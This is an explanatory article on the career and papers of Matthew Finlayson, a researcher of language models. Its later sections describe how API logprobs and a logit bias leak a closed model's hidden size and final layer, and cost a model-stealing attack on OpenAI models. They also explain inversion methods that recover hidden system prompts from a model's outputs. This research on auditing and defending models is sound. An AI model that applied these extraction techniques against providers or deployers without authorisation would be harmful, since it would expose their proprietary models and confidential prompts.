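# Matthew Finlayson: career and research on language models

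## Who is Matthew Finlayson?

Matthew Finlayson is a PhD candidate in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC). He studies language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of his work is on what outsiders can learn about closed models, whose makers keep the weights (the numbers set by training) private. Customers can use these models only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. In *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a lecture to a USC class, Finlayson (2026) calls this field "language model forensics". In 2024 he and his advisors estimated the size of an internal layer of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo through its API. He has since worked on geometric signatures in a model's outputs that identify the model that produced them.

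### From Harvard to USC

According to his 2024 CV, Finlayson attended Harvard from September 2015 to May 2021 and earned a joint degree in computer science and linguistics with highest honors. From January 2019 he did research there under Stuart Shieber, a computational linguist, and Yonatan Belinkov, who studies the inner workings of language models. He was a teaching fellow for Harvard's computational linguistics course, for which he also developed material, and head teaching fellow for CS-51, a programming course. He spent one summer building a health-record app for clinicians who work with refugees and another at Microsoft working on text prediction in Office.

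From August 2021 to July 2023, Finlayson worked at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, as a predoctoral researcher, a fixed-term post that people take before a PhD. He was on the Aristo team, under Peter Clark and Ashish Sabharwal. A speaker biography from those years on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, lists his interests as linguistics and formal language theory, applied to language models, and does not mention closed models.

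Finlayson started at USC in August 2023 with two advisors, Swabha Swayamdipta and Xiang Ren, and belongs to both of their groups. According to her USC profile, Swayamdipta joined the faculty in fall 2022 after a postdoc at AI2 and the University of Washington, and she leads the DILL Lab (datasets, interpretability, language and learning). Ren's group is the INK Lab.

During his PhD, according to his later CV, Finlayson was a research intern in Meta's generative AI group in 2024, under Aasish Pappu, and a teaching assistant for USC's course on applied natural language processing. In 2025 he visited the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley for its special year on large language models. That year he also received a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, after an honorable mention in 2023. His invited talks were about formal languages and instruction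 learning in 2022, finding ChatGPT's hidden size in 2024, and, at the University of Utah in 2025, "the search for unforgeable language model signatures".

He has since passed his qualifying exams, and he was still at USC in June 2026, according to his affiliation in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026). On his homepage, Finlayson describes aims broader than forensics. He wants better methods for building, sampling from and interpreting language models, and hopes to get them from theory.

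### Three papers outside his main line

The broadest of Finlayson's PhD papers on topics other than closed models is a survey of how language models produce text after training. A language model only supplies probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so another procedure has to turn them into text. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), on which Finlayson is one of three co-second authors, distinguishes procedures that pick one token at a time from "meta-generation", which calls the whole model repeatedly. For example, a program might have the model write several solutions to a math problem, check them with a calculator and keep the most common answer. The rest of the survey covers speed and cost.

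One reason not to stop at a single sample is that the model's probabilities have defects. Plain sampling can produce incoherent text, while searching for the most probable text can produce endless repetition or even an empty string. Another reason is that users may want output unlike the training text, such as text without the insults found on the web. Welleck and colleagues thought that better models might make it unnecessary to correct for defects in the probabilities. But they suspected that some of these defects come from the model's design, including its softmax step (explained below), and they cited Finlayson's work on this point.

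NeurIPS (2024), one of the main machine learning conferences, selected *Beyond Decoding*, a tutorial on the same material with Sean Welleck, Hailey Schoelkopf and Finlayson as speakers. According to the schedule on the presenters' site (2024), Finlayson taught the half-hour section on token-by-token generation.

At Meta, Finlayson worked on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Developers often train models further for this, using questions, documents and human-written answers. In *Post-training an LLM for RAG?*, Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) suspected that the human-written answers do harm. People often wrote them without seeing the documents, so the answers may not match the documents. The model would also rarely produce such answers itself, and training on them can push it to state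 things it never learned.

To fix this, they had the model write its own training answers. Llama 3, a Meta model with public weights, answered each question several times under different prompts, with and without the documents. The same model then compared the candidates with the human answer in a knockout tournament and kept the most correct one, or a refusal if none was correct. The team tested the result on nine question-answering datasets, with a larger Llama model as grader. After this training, the 70-billion-parameter version was right on 80.1% of the questions it attempted, compared with 75.2% after training on the human answers and 73.8% without either kind of training. The difference was far larger when the model got no documents. Training on human answers then cut its accuracy on attempted questions from 69.7% to 44.5%, while training on its own answers cut it only to 65.9%.

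Much of this gain comes from better selection of which questions to decline. The 70-billion-parameter model refused more questions than before, and its share of correct answers across all questions did not rise (67.9%, compared with 68.2% at the start). The change is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Finlayson and colleagues also acknowledge that their training set had quality problems and that the advantage might shrink with better data.

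The third paper, *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), also concerns what a model learns from its training text. Its first author, Ryan Wang, was an undergraduate whom Finlayson mentored, and part of the work dates from the Simons visit. Developers usually filter toxic text out of training data so that models will not imitate it, but a model trained without such text is also worse at recognizing it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues changed the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, to try to teach models to understand toxic text without generating it.

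Ordinary training goes through a text token by token. At each position the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The new method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), starts with a classifier that marks tokens as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens there are two versions:

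- The masked version sets the loss to zero, so the model gets no push toward producing the token.
- The unlikelihood version sets the loss to −log(1 − p), which pushes against it. A probability of 0.9 for the risky token costs 2.3, a probability of 0.1 only about 0.1.

In both versions, the risky token stays in the text the model reads. The model has to draw on an insult to predict the harmless words that follow it, so training still shapes how it represents such language.

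Wang and colleagues tried this on the last 4 billion training tokens of OLMo 1B, a small open model from AI2, with toxic Reddit text making up about 5% of the mix. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, both versions produced models that wrote less toxic text and whose internal states better separated toxic comments from harmless ones. In a second experiment, they marked the names of invented authors as high-risk and then asked the model about these people. One of the names appeared in 34.3% of answers after ordinary training, compared with 4.1% for the masked version and 1.5% for the unlikelihood version.

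Fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8% and 22.3% with the two versions of the method, though the model scored only 3.5% before training on the data. The unlikelihood version also made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. The results are for a one-billion-parameter model late in its training, and Wang and colleagues did not have the budget to train one from scratch. They left open whether the method would help against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

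### How a model scores the next token

Finlayson's main line of work rests on the last step of a language model's computation, which is simple enough to do by hand.

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h, where d is the model's hidden size. Its final layer is the unembedding matrix W, which has d columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the model's fixed vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, and the full list of v logits is the matrix product Wh.

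Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results, so that

p_i = e^(ℓ_i) / (e^(ℓ_1) + … + e^(ℓ_v)),

where ℓ_i is the logit of token i. APIs that disclose probabilities usually give their logarithms, or logprobs. Taking the logarithm of the formula shows that a logprob is just the logit minus one number, the logarithm of the sum, which is the same for every token. Someone who sees all the logprobs therefore knows the logits up to a common shift.

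A toy model might have four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a hidden size of 2. If some text leads to the hidden state (0.6, 0.8) and token A has the row (2, 1), then A's logit is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The other tokens' logits are calculated the same way.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.798 | −0.226 |
| B | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | 0.072 | −2.626 |
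| C | (0, −2) | −1.6 | 0.022 | −3.826 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.108 | −2.226 |

The common shift here is 2.226, as a comparison of the logit and logprob columns confirms.

For any hidden state (x, y), this W gives the logits 2x + y, −2x + y, −2y and 0. D's logit is always 0, and the other three always add up to 0. Because the model computes all four logits from only two numbers, its outputs lie on a two-dimensional plane inside a four-dimensional space. D can never be the model's first choice, even if it is always the right next word, because three numbers that add up to zero cannot all be negative.

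This is the softmax bottleneck. Whenever d is smaller than v, the logits fill at most d of the v dimensions, so the model cannot produce most conceivable outputs. In real models, d is much smaller than v. Finlayson and colleagues work with a version of Olmo 3, another open model from AI2, that has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. Its logits satisfy at least 96,256 equations, compared with two for the toy model.

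The toy example exaggerates how easily a token can be prevented from ever coming first. In two dimensions, this happens to D because its row lies inside the triangle formed by the other three rows. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nearly all random points lie on the outside of the cloud, even when there are many more points than dimensions. So in a large model, nearly any token should be able to come first for some hidden state. The restriction shows up in the exact values of the logits and in the order of long lists of tokens.

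It also holds after the softmax. In the toy model, the logprobs of A, B and C always add up to three times the logprob of D (in the table, both equal −6.678). A different prompt changes the hidden state and therefore all four logprobs, but not this relation, which depends only on W. The maker of a closed model keeps W secret, but every customer can see the logprobs if the API returns them.

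## What did he study before turning to closed models?

The earliest paper on Finlayson's homepage is about grammar, and its method requires full access to a model. He wrote it at Harvard as joint first author with Aaron Mueller of Johns Hopkins University. He then worked on instructions, mathematics and prompting at AI2. In 2023 he began studying the softmax bottleneck, at first to improve the text a model generates.

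### How a model makes a verb agree with its subject

An English present-tense verb has to match its subject ("the key is", "the keys are"). This is harder when another noun comes in between, as in "the key to the cabinets is". By 2021, researchers knew that language models usually give the right form a higher probability even then, but not how the models do it. Some had trained small classifiers to read grammatical information off a model's internal state. If such a classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it.

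Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, changed the model's internal state instead and watched what happened to the verb. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for finding out how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. Here the intermediate steps are neurons, the individual numbers that a model computes in each of its layers. Shieber and Belinkov had helped to bring the technique to language models a year earlier, in a study of gender bias. For agreement, it works like this:

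1. Give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete", and divide the probability of the wrong verb form ("confuse") by that of the right one ("confuses"). A model that knows the rule gives a ratio below 1.
2. Swap the subject's number, so that the prompt is "The athletes", and calculate the same ratio again, still with "confuse" on top. Since "confuse" is now correct, the ratio should be above 1.
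3. Divide the second ratio by the first and subtract 1. This is the total effect of the swap.
4. Go back to the original prompt, but set a single neuron to the value it had under the swapped prompt. The relative change in the ratio is that neuron's indirect effect.

Suppose the wrong form is 1/50 as likely as the right one, for both singular and plural subjects. The ratio is 1/50 before the swap and 50 after it, so the total effect is 50 ÷ (1/50) − 1 = 2,499. If setting one neuron to its swapped value raises the ratio from 0.02 to 0.03, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.03 ÷ 0.02 − 1 = 0.5.

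The total effect measures how strongly the model prefers the right form, not how often it gets the verb right. A model that makes the wrong form 1/5 as likely as the right one would also choose correctly every time, but its total effect would be only 24. The reported figures are also averages of ratios, so a few prompts on which the model is extremely confident can raise them a lot.

For the study, Finlayson and colleagues generated 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. They used templates so that a model could not simply rely on word combinations it had seen in training.

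| Structure | Example | Subject directly before verb? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | Yes |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Yes |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | No |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | No |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | No |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | No |

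Most of the experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with public weights, in five sizes from 6 to 48 layers. For comparison, they also included two other models of the time: Transformer-XL, which can draw on a longer stretch of text, and XLNet, which learns by predicting the words of a sentence in many different orders.

When the subject came directly before the verb, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. If the model's preference for the right verb form were equally strong for singular and plural subjects, effects of this size would make the right form roughly 30 to 70 times as likely as the wrong one. Models with random weights had effects near zero, so the preference comes from training. It did not grow steadily with model size. Finlayson and colleagues had expected it to, because larger models choose the right form more often.

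Adverbs between the subject and verb made the effects larger, probably because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which raises the probability of both verb forms but raises the right one more. A noun in between made the effects smaller. In every structure, GPT-2 preferred the right verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, perhaps because it treats the plural form as the default.

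The paper's main result came from the indirect effects. In each layer, the team took the 5% of neurons with the largest effects and plotted how those effects changed from the bottom of the model to the top. When the subject came directly before the verb, the effects kept growing toward the top. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that both models have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet had a single pattern for all six structures, and the team suspected that training on shuffled word orders had kept it from developing a separate mechanism for neighboring words.

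The evidence for a single mechanism in XLNet is mixed. If XLNet used one mechanism everywhere, the same neurons should matter in every structure, but its important neurons overlapped less across structures than those of the other models. In GPT-2, the overlap was greater between linguistically similar structures.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) later extended the method in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, adding French, German, Dutch and Finnish, along with models trained to fill in blanks. They again found two patterns. They also ruled out the possibility that the neurons behind the adjacent-word pattern just track common word pairs, since the neurons that matter for pairs like "coaxial cable" were almost entirely different. Both studies found that different layers matter depending on whether the subject is next to the verb. Describing this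 as two mechanisms is an interpretation, because the 2022 study could not tell whether the patterns come from two mechanisms or from one whose result the model uses in different ways.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) might seem to contradict this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. They studied seven open models: GPT-2 XL, which was also in the 2021 study, and six newer than any in that study. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, they picked out the 1% of a model's units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. The sets of units for different types of agreement (subject with verb, "these" with "books", "girls" with "themselves") shared on average 15% to 23% of their units, but overlapped only 6% to 8% with the sets for phenomena other than agreement.

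The 2021 study varied the sentence around one type of agreement to find which neurons change the choice of verb, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues varied the type of agreement to find which units react to an error. They did not compare adjacent subjects with distant ones or follow the effects from layer to layer, so their work neither replicates nor refutes the earlier result. A model could well share units between types of agreement and still treat nearby and distant subjects differently.

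They also did not test separately whether the shared units are the ones that agreement depends on. Their causal evidence comes from switching off the units for a phenomenon, which lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Google's Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek's model.

### Instructions, mathematics and prompts at AI2

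The four AI2 papers test what the models of 2022 and 2023 could do. Their scores are outdated, since today's models prove theorems that had gone unproven for decades. Some of the papers' findings about how to test a model are more relevant today than the scores.

In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (2022), Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues studied which instructions are hard for a model to follow. English instructions differ in too many ways at once to give a clear answer, so they used regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text. The pattern (ab)*, for example, means "ab, any number of times", so the string abab matches it and aab does not. The model's task was to predict whether a given string matched a given pattern. They trained it on 1,000 patterns with 20 strings each and tested it on patterns that were not in the training data.

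The model, a version of Google's T5 with 1.2 billion parameters, answered 97.1% of questions correctly for the average pattern. By a stricter measure, it learned 89.6% of the test patterns to at least 90% accuracy. The rest had some features in common:

- Some patterns require counting in cycles, such as (aa)*, which only matches an even number of a's. The model learned 71.9% of the patterns in the class that includes these, and 91.9% of the others.
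- Some patterns match a large number of strings. The model learned 57.5% of the patterns that match more than 64 strings, and 95.1% of those that match fewer.
- Accuracy also fell when checking a string meant keeping track of many intermediate states.

Patterns with parts the model had not seen in training also looked harder, but only because they tended to be longer. The difference disappeared among patterns with the same number of operations.

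The team then built a dataset, Hard RegSet, from patterns with all three features and trained the model again on it. The model learned 65.6% of the test instructions to at least 90% accuracy, and 15.2% perfectly. When the team tested this model on the original, mostly easier patterns, it learned 11.0% of them. A model that had learned how the notation works would not have failed there, since both sets use the same few operators. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that vague English instructions may be hard for the same reason as patterns that match many strings. They acknowledged that this was speculation, and the analogy is loose because a regular expression is never ambiguous.

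*Līla* (Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues, 2022) is a mathematics benchmark on which Finlayson and Swaroop Mishra share first authorship. Earlier tests each covered a narrow kind of problem, so a good score could overstate a model's mathematical ability. *Līla* combines 20 existing datasets into 23 tasks, from arithmetic to calculus and linear algebra, and adds Python programs that compute the answers. It contains about 134,000 questions. The best model, OpenAI's Codex, scored 60.4%, which probably overstates its ability because the measure gives partial credit.

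They also trained their own model, Bhāskara, with 2.7 billion parameters. It scored 48.0% when it wrote a program and Python ran it, but only 25.2% when it gave the answer directly. So the model could often set up a calculation it could not carry out. Programs helped in every area of mathematics except geometry.

Finlayson was third author on *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a paper on whether language models solve problems with several steps better when each step has its own prompt. The usual method at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt. In decomposed prompting, one prompt breaks the problem into smaller questions. Each question goes to a separate prompt with its own examples, or to an ordinary program such as a search engine, and the answers come back to the first prompt.

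In one test, GPT-3 had to take a given letter, such as the third, from every word in a name and join the letters. It could not learn to do this from a few examples. With decomposed prompting, its accuracy stayed close to 100% as the names grew longer, while with chain-of-thought prompting it fell. Writing the same steps into a single prompt did not work as well, so splitting them into separate prompts itself helped.

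The gains on arithmetic were also large, from 36% to 50.6% on one set of word problems (GSM8K) and from 78% to 95% on another (MultiArith), but they came from extracting answers more reliably, not from better reasoning. The standard method looked for the number after the words "answer is" and marked the model wrong if it had phrased its conclusion differently. Khot and colleagues instead used a second prompt to have a model read the reasoning and pick out the answer.

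The last of the four papers is also about how to score a model fairly. Finlayson lists it on his homepage as *Attentiveness to Answer Choices Doesn't Always Entail High QA Accuracy*, though it was later retitled. Researchers often give a model a multiple-choice question and count the option with the highest probability as its answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues had pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that this method can pick the wrong option. If the right option is "whirlpool bath", the model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not among the options, and a wrong option can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

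In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues showed that synonyms of the answer options cannot change a model's answer if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, that leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, still less than 0.55.

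Listing the options in the prompt and adding an example or two easily brings models into this safe range, but whether accuracy also rose depended on the model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the rank correlation between accuracy and the probability assigned to the listed options was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. For OPT 30B, trained only to predict text, it was −0.84, meaning that accuracy tended to fall as that probability rose. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advised including the options in prompts for instruction-trained models and leaving them out for the others.

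### Why it works to cut off unlikely tokens

Finlayson's next paper also concerns misplaced probability. A model gives some probability even to tokens that make no sense, so plain sampling can produce incoherent text. The usual remedy is truncation sampling, which discards all tokens below some threshold and chooses among the rest. Popular versions such as top-k and nucleus sampling set the threshold differently. They work well in practice, but nobody had explained precisely why.

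In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) used the fact that probabilities add up to 1 to identify some of the tokens that can really come next. Suppose a model has errors but always gives each token at least 95% of its true probability. The tokens that can really come next then receive at least 95% of the total, which leaves at most 5% for all the others. Any token with more than 5% must therefore be one that can really come next.

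In the general version, t_i is the true probability of token i and p_i the model's. If the model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more than δ, then every p_j is at least e^(−δ) × t_j. Adding this up over all tokens except i gives

1 − p_i ≥ e^(−δ) × (1 − t_i).

If a token cannot occur, t_i is 0, so p_i is at most 1 − e^(−δ). A threshold at that level removes every such token.

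This explains why truncation can work, but not where to put the threshold, because δ is unknown. The only bound on δ that needs no further assumptions comes from the smallest probability the model gives to any token, and it leads to a threshold so high that no token passes. A word's "true" probability is also unclear. Finlayson and colleagues took the true distribution to be the one behind the text on the internet.

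A threshold also cannot remove a bad token while keeping a good one that has a lower probability. Finlayson and colleagues showed how to use the softmax bottleneck to do this, at least for errors that the bottleneck causes.

A model with a bottleneck usually cannot output the true distribution, so training pushes it toward the closest one it can produce. "Closest" here means the lowest cross-entropy, the average of the loss −log p under the true probabilities. At that point, no small change to the hidden state reduces the loss any further. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

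Wᵀp = Wᵀt,

where Wᵀ is the unembedding matrix with rows and columns exchanged. In words, if one averages the rows of W, weighting each token's row by its probability, the model's probabilities and the true ones give the same result. The true distribution is unknown, but it has to be one of those that satisfy this equation. If all of them give a token a probability above zero, the token can really occur and deserves to be kept.

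We can work this out for the small four-token toy model from the previous section. Its rows for A, B and C add up to zero, and the row for D is zero. So the only way to change the probabilities without changing the weighted average is to add the same amount to A, B and C and subtract three times that amount from D, or the reverse. Because no probability can fall below zero, each token's probability can vary only within a narrow range.

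| Token | Model's probability | Possible true probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.798 | 0.776 to 0.834 |
| B | 0.072 | 0.051 to 0.108 |
| C | 0.022 | 0 to 0.058 |
| D | 0.108 | 0 to 0.173 |

Token B must be a real possibility, while D may be just an error, even though the model gives D the higher probability. Any probability threshold that keeps B therefore also keeps D. The new method, basis-aware sampling, keeps only tokens that can be proven to be real possibilities, so it keeps A and B and discards the other two. Discarding D may be a mistake, since it could still be a good token.

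In practice, Finlayson and colleagues combined this test with the one behind truncation, so a possible true distribution has to satisfy both. For the prompt "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gave some implausible continuations a high probability. The combined method rejected several of them and kept sensible ones to which the model had given lower probability. In pilot studies, it beat the threshold methods on both automatic measures and human judgments when the settings kept the text close to the model's top choices.

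That is a limited success, and the proof assumes a perfectly trained model whose errors all come from the bottleneck. For a real model, the test also requires solving thousands of equations for each candidate token, instead of comparing one number with a threshold. Finlayson used the matrix W here to find out which of a model's probabilities to trust, and he later used the same relationship in reverse, to learn about a closed model's matrix from its probabilities alone.

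## What can a closed model's outputs reveal?

OpenAI did not disclose the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, but in early 2024 its API returned enough probabilities for outsiders to estimate it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) explained how in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which came out in March 2024 and later appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling. Their method relies on the softmax bottleneck, which confines a model's outputs to a d-dimensional space, where d is the hidden size. They call this space the model's image.

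### Finding a model's image

Finlayson and colleagues subtract the average logprob from every entry to remove the unknown shift between logprobs and logits. The toy model's logprobs in the first section (−0.226, −2.626, −3.826 and −2.226) average −2.226, and subtracting it gives (2, −0.4, −1.6, 0). These centred logits equal the original logits because the toy model's logits always sum to zero. In other models the two differ, but the centred logits still fill at most d dimensions.

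Token D's centred logit is 0 for every prompt, so the toy model cannot produce (2, −1, −2, 1), even though these numbers add up to zero, as centred logits must. This output must have come from another model.

An outsider can find the image without knowing W. For the toy model, two outputs are enough, as long as one is not a multiple of the other. Every other output is a combination of them, for example:

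(1, 1, −2, 0) = 1.25 × (2, −0.4, −1.6, 0) − 0.75 × (2, −2, 0, 0).

The outputs of a model with hidden size d vary along d independent directions. Someone who does not know d can find it by collecting outputs until new ones stop adding directions. Rounding errors make this point hard to identify, so Finlayson and colleagues calculate the singular values of the collected outputs, which measure how much the outputs vary along each direction, from most to least. The values drop to almost zero after the first d, which reveals the hidden size.

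This requires the logprobs of far more tokens than the top five that OpenAI's API returned. But customers could also set a logit bias, a number that the API adds to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. Its normal use is to block or encourage certain words. A large bias pushes any token into the top five, and a comparison with the usual top token then gives the original logprob:

log p_i = log p′_i − β − log p′_top + log p_top,

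where β is the bias and the primes mark values after the bias. In the toy model, adding 5 to C's logit gives C a logprob of −0.264 and lowers A's from −0.226 to −1.664. C's original logprob is therefore −0.264 − 5 + 1.664 − 0.226 = −3.826, which is correct. With four tokens per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries.

OpenAI's API made this harder by returning slightly different numbers for the same query, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The gap between the two most likely tokens showed which copy had answered, so the team could sort the results. They estimated that finding the full image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between $410 and $2,724, depending on how consistent the API's responses were. Finding just the hidden size is cheaper, because slightly more than d tokens are enough. Once someone has the image, each further output takes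 about 800 queries, since d of its values determine the rest.

### How large was gpt-3.5-turbo?

Finlayson and colleagues first tried the method on open models from the Pythia family, with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024. The singular values dropped exactly at the known hidden size each time.

Finlayson and his coauthors collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024. The drop in singular values came between the 4,600th and 4,650th, which they took as an upper limit on the model's hidden size. They inferred their estimate of 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two, and because errors can only make the space of outputs look larger, since a corrupted output adds a direction of its own. With 504 corrupted outputs, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would seem to have one of 4,600.

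That is about one output in twelve, and the paper gives no separate evidence of so many errors. Erdil (2024) suggested 4,608 instead in *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post explaining the paper on the forum LessWrong. A model of this size would run efficiently on Nvidia's A100 chip, because 4,608 (9 × 512) and the chip's 108 processing units are both multiples of 9. Erdil gave 4,608 about even odds. It has the advantage of lying inside the measured range.

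The estimate of the model's total size is weaker still. Most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. But they noted that it could be a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. In that case the total could be much higher.

### Silent updates and borrowed models

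A model's image also works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from a small Pythia model, saved after 120,000 steps of training, and compared it with the images of other models. The output fit only the image of the version that produced it, and not those of the versions saved just before and after. An auditor can identify a model this way without knowing the prompt, because a model's image is the same for all prompts.

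A customer who has stored a model's image can therefore check later whether the provider has changed the model:

| Outputs for the same prompt | Image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or training that left the final layer alone |
| Different | Changed by a low-rank update | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning |
| Different | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

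The toy model shows why the image separates these cases. If the provider adds a hidden instruction to every prompt, the hidden state and the logprobs change, but D's centred logit stays 0. If further training moves D's row in W from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0), D's centred logit becomes 0.075 times the first entry of the hidden state, which is rarely 0. The LoRA row is only a proposal, because Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient way to detect such an update.

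They also suggested using the image to catch companies that sell access to an open model in breach of its license. If a company's outputs lie in the open model's image, the company is almost certainly using that model, because two images are very unlikely to match by chance. A company whose outputs lie outside the image may still be using the model, since a little fine-tuning is enough to change the image.

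### A bug or a feature?

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had found the same leak and treated it as a security problem. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
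| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes but asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. So the method can give exact answers for closed models, but outsiders cannot use these results to check Finlayson's figure of 4,096, which was also for a later version of the model. The drop does not always match the official size. Carlini and colleagues got 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

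For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the final layer W, up to an unknown linear transformation. This is essentially what Finlayson and colleagues call the image, since many different matrices produce the same image and the outputs do not show which one the model uses. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers.

Much of their paper is about defenses. A provider can remove the logit bias, replace it with a list of banned tokens, or forbid its use together with logprobs. It can also add noise to the outputs, or add small fake dimensions that make the model look wider than it is. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team said they had found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed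 on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted queries that combine logprobs with a logit bias, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to see the leak as a feature because it lets customers check whether a model has changed and lets providers establish a model's identity without publishing the weights. They argued that the leak does little harm, because a competitor cannot use the hidden size to rebuild the model or improve its own. Methods for copying a model from its outputs already existed, and the leak only made them cheaper. Removing the logit bias would stop the leak, but customers would lose a useful tool.

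Like Finlayson's team, Carlini and colleagues saw no practical consequences of learning one layer, though they thought later attacks might build on it. A harder problem for Finlayson's argument is that providers decide what the API returns. Customers most need an audit when a provider wants to hide a change, but that is also when the provider has the least reason to return the outputs an audit requires.

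### Recovering hidden prompts

Finlayson's next paper on logprobs gave providers a stronger reason to restrict them. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the model's outputs. They saw the main use as finding system messages, the instructions a company puts before the user's text. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, with Murtaza Nazir as first author.

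One of the co-authors, John Morris of Cornell University, had earlier trained an "inverter", a second language model that takes logprobs as input and outputs a guess at the prompt. It used only the logprobs for the first token of the answer, because a full list has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The new method needs only about d logprobs per token, which contain the same information as the full list because the outputs lie in a d-dimensional image. For gpt-3.5-turbo, that means around 4,600 numbers instead of 100,277 (here the team used the measured size, not 4,096). The new inverter can therefore use logprobs for 21 tokens of the answer and still take in fewer numbers than one full list contains.

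More steps help because a model often returns to parts of its prompt as it writes. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear".

The main tests used Llama 2 Chat as the target. On prompts similar to the training data, the best earlier method recovered 23% exactly. The new inverter recovered 24% from one step and 51% from 64 steps, so the gain came from the extra steps. On prompts asking for code, which the inverter had not seen in training, it recovered 60% exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. On a set of conversation prompts, it recovered only 13%, compared with 7% before.

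The inverter did worse on other models. For the chat version of Llama 3, it recovered 33% of the familiar prompts and 22% of the code prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspected that the model's more thorough safety training made it harder to invert. The base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, tends to repeat its prompt word for word, so asking for the prompt works well. The best request recovered more than 60% of the code prompts and more than 60% of the conversation prompts, compared with 48% and 35% for the inverter.

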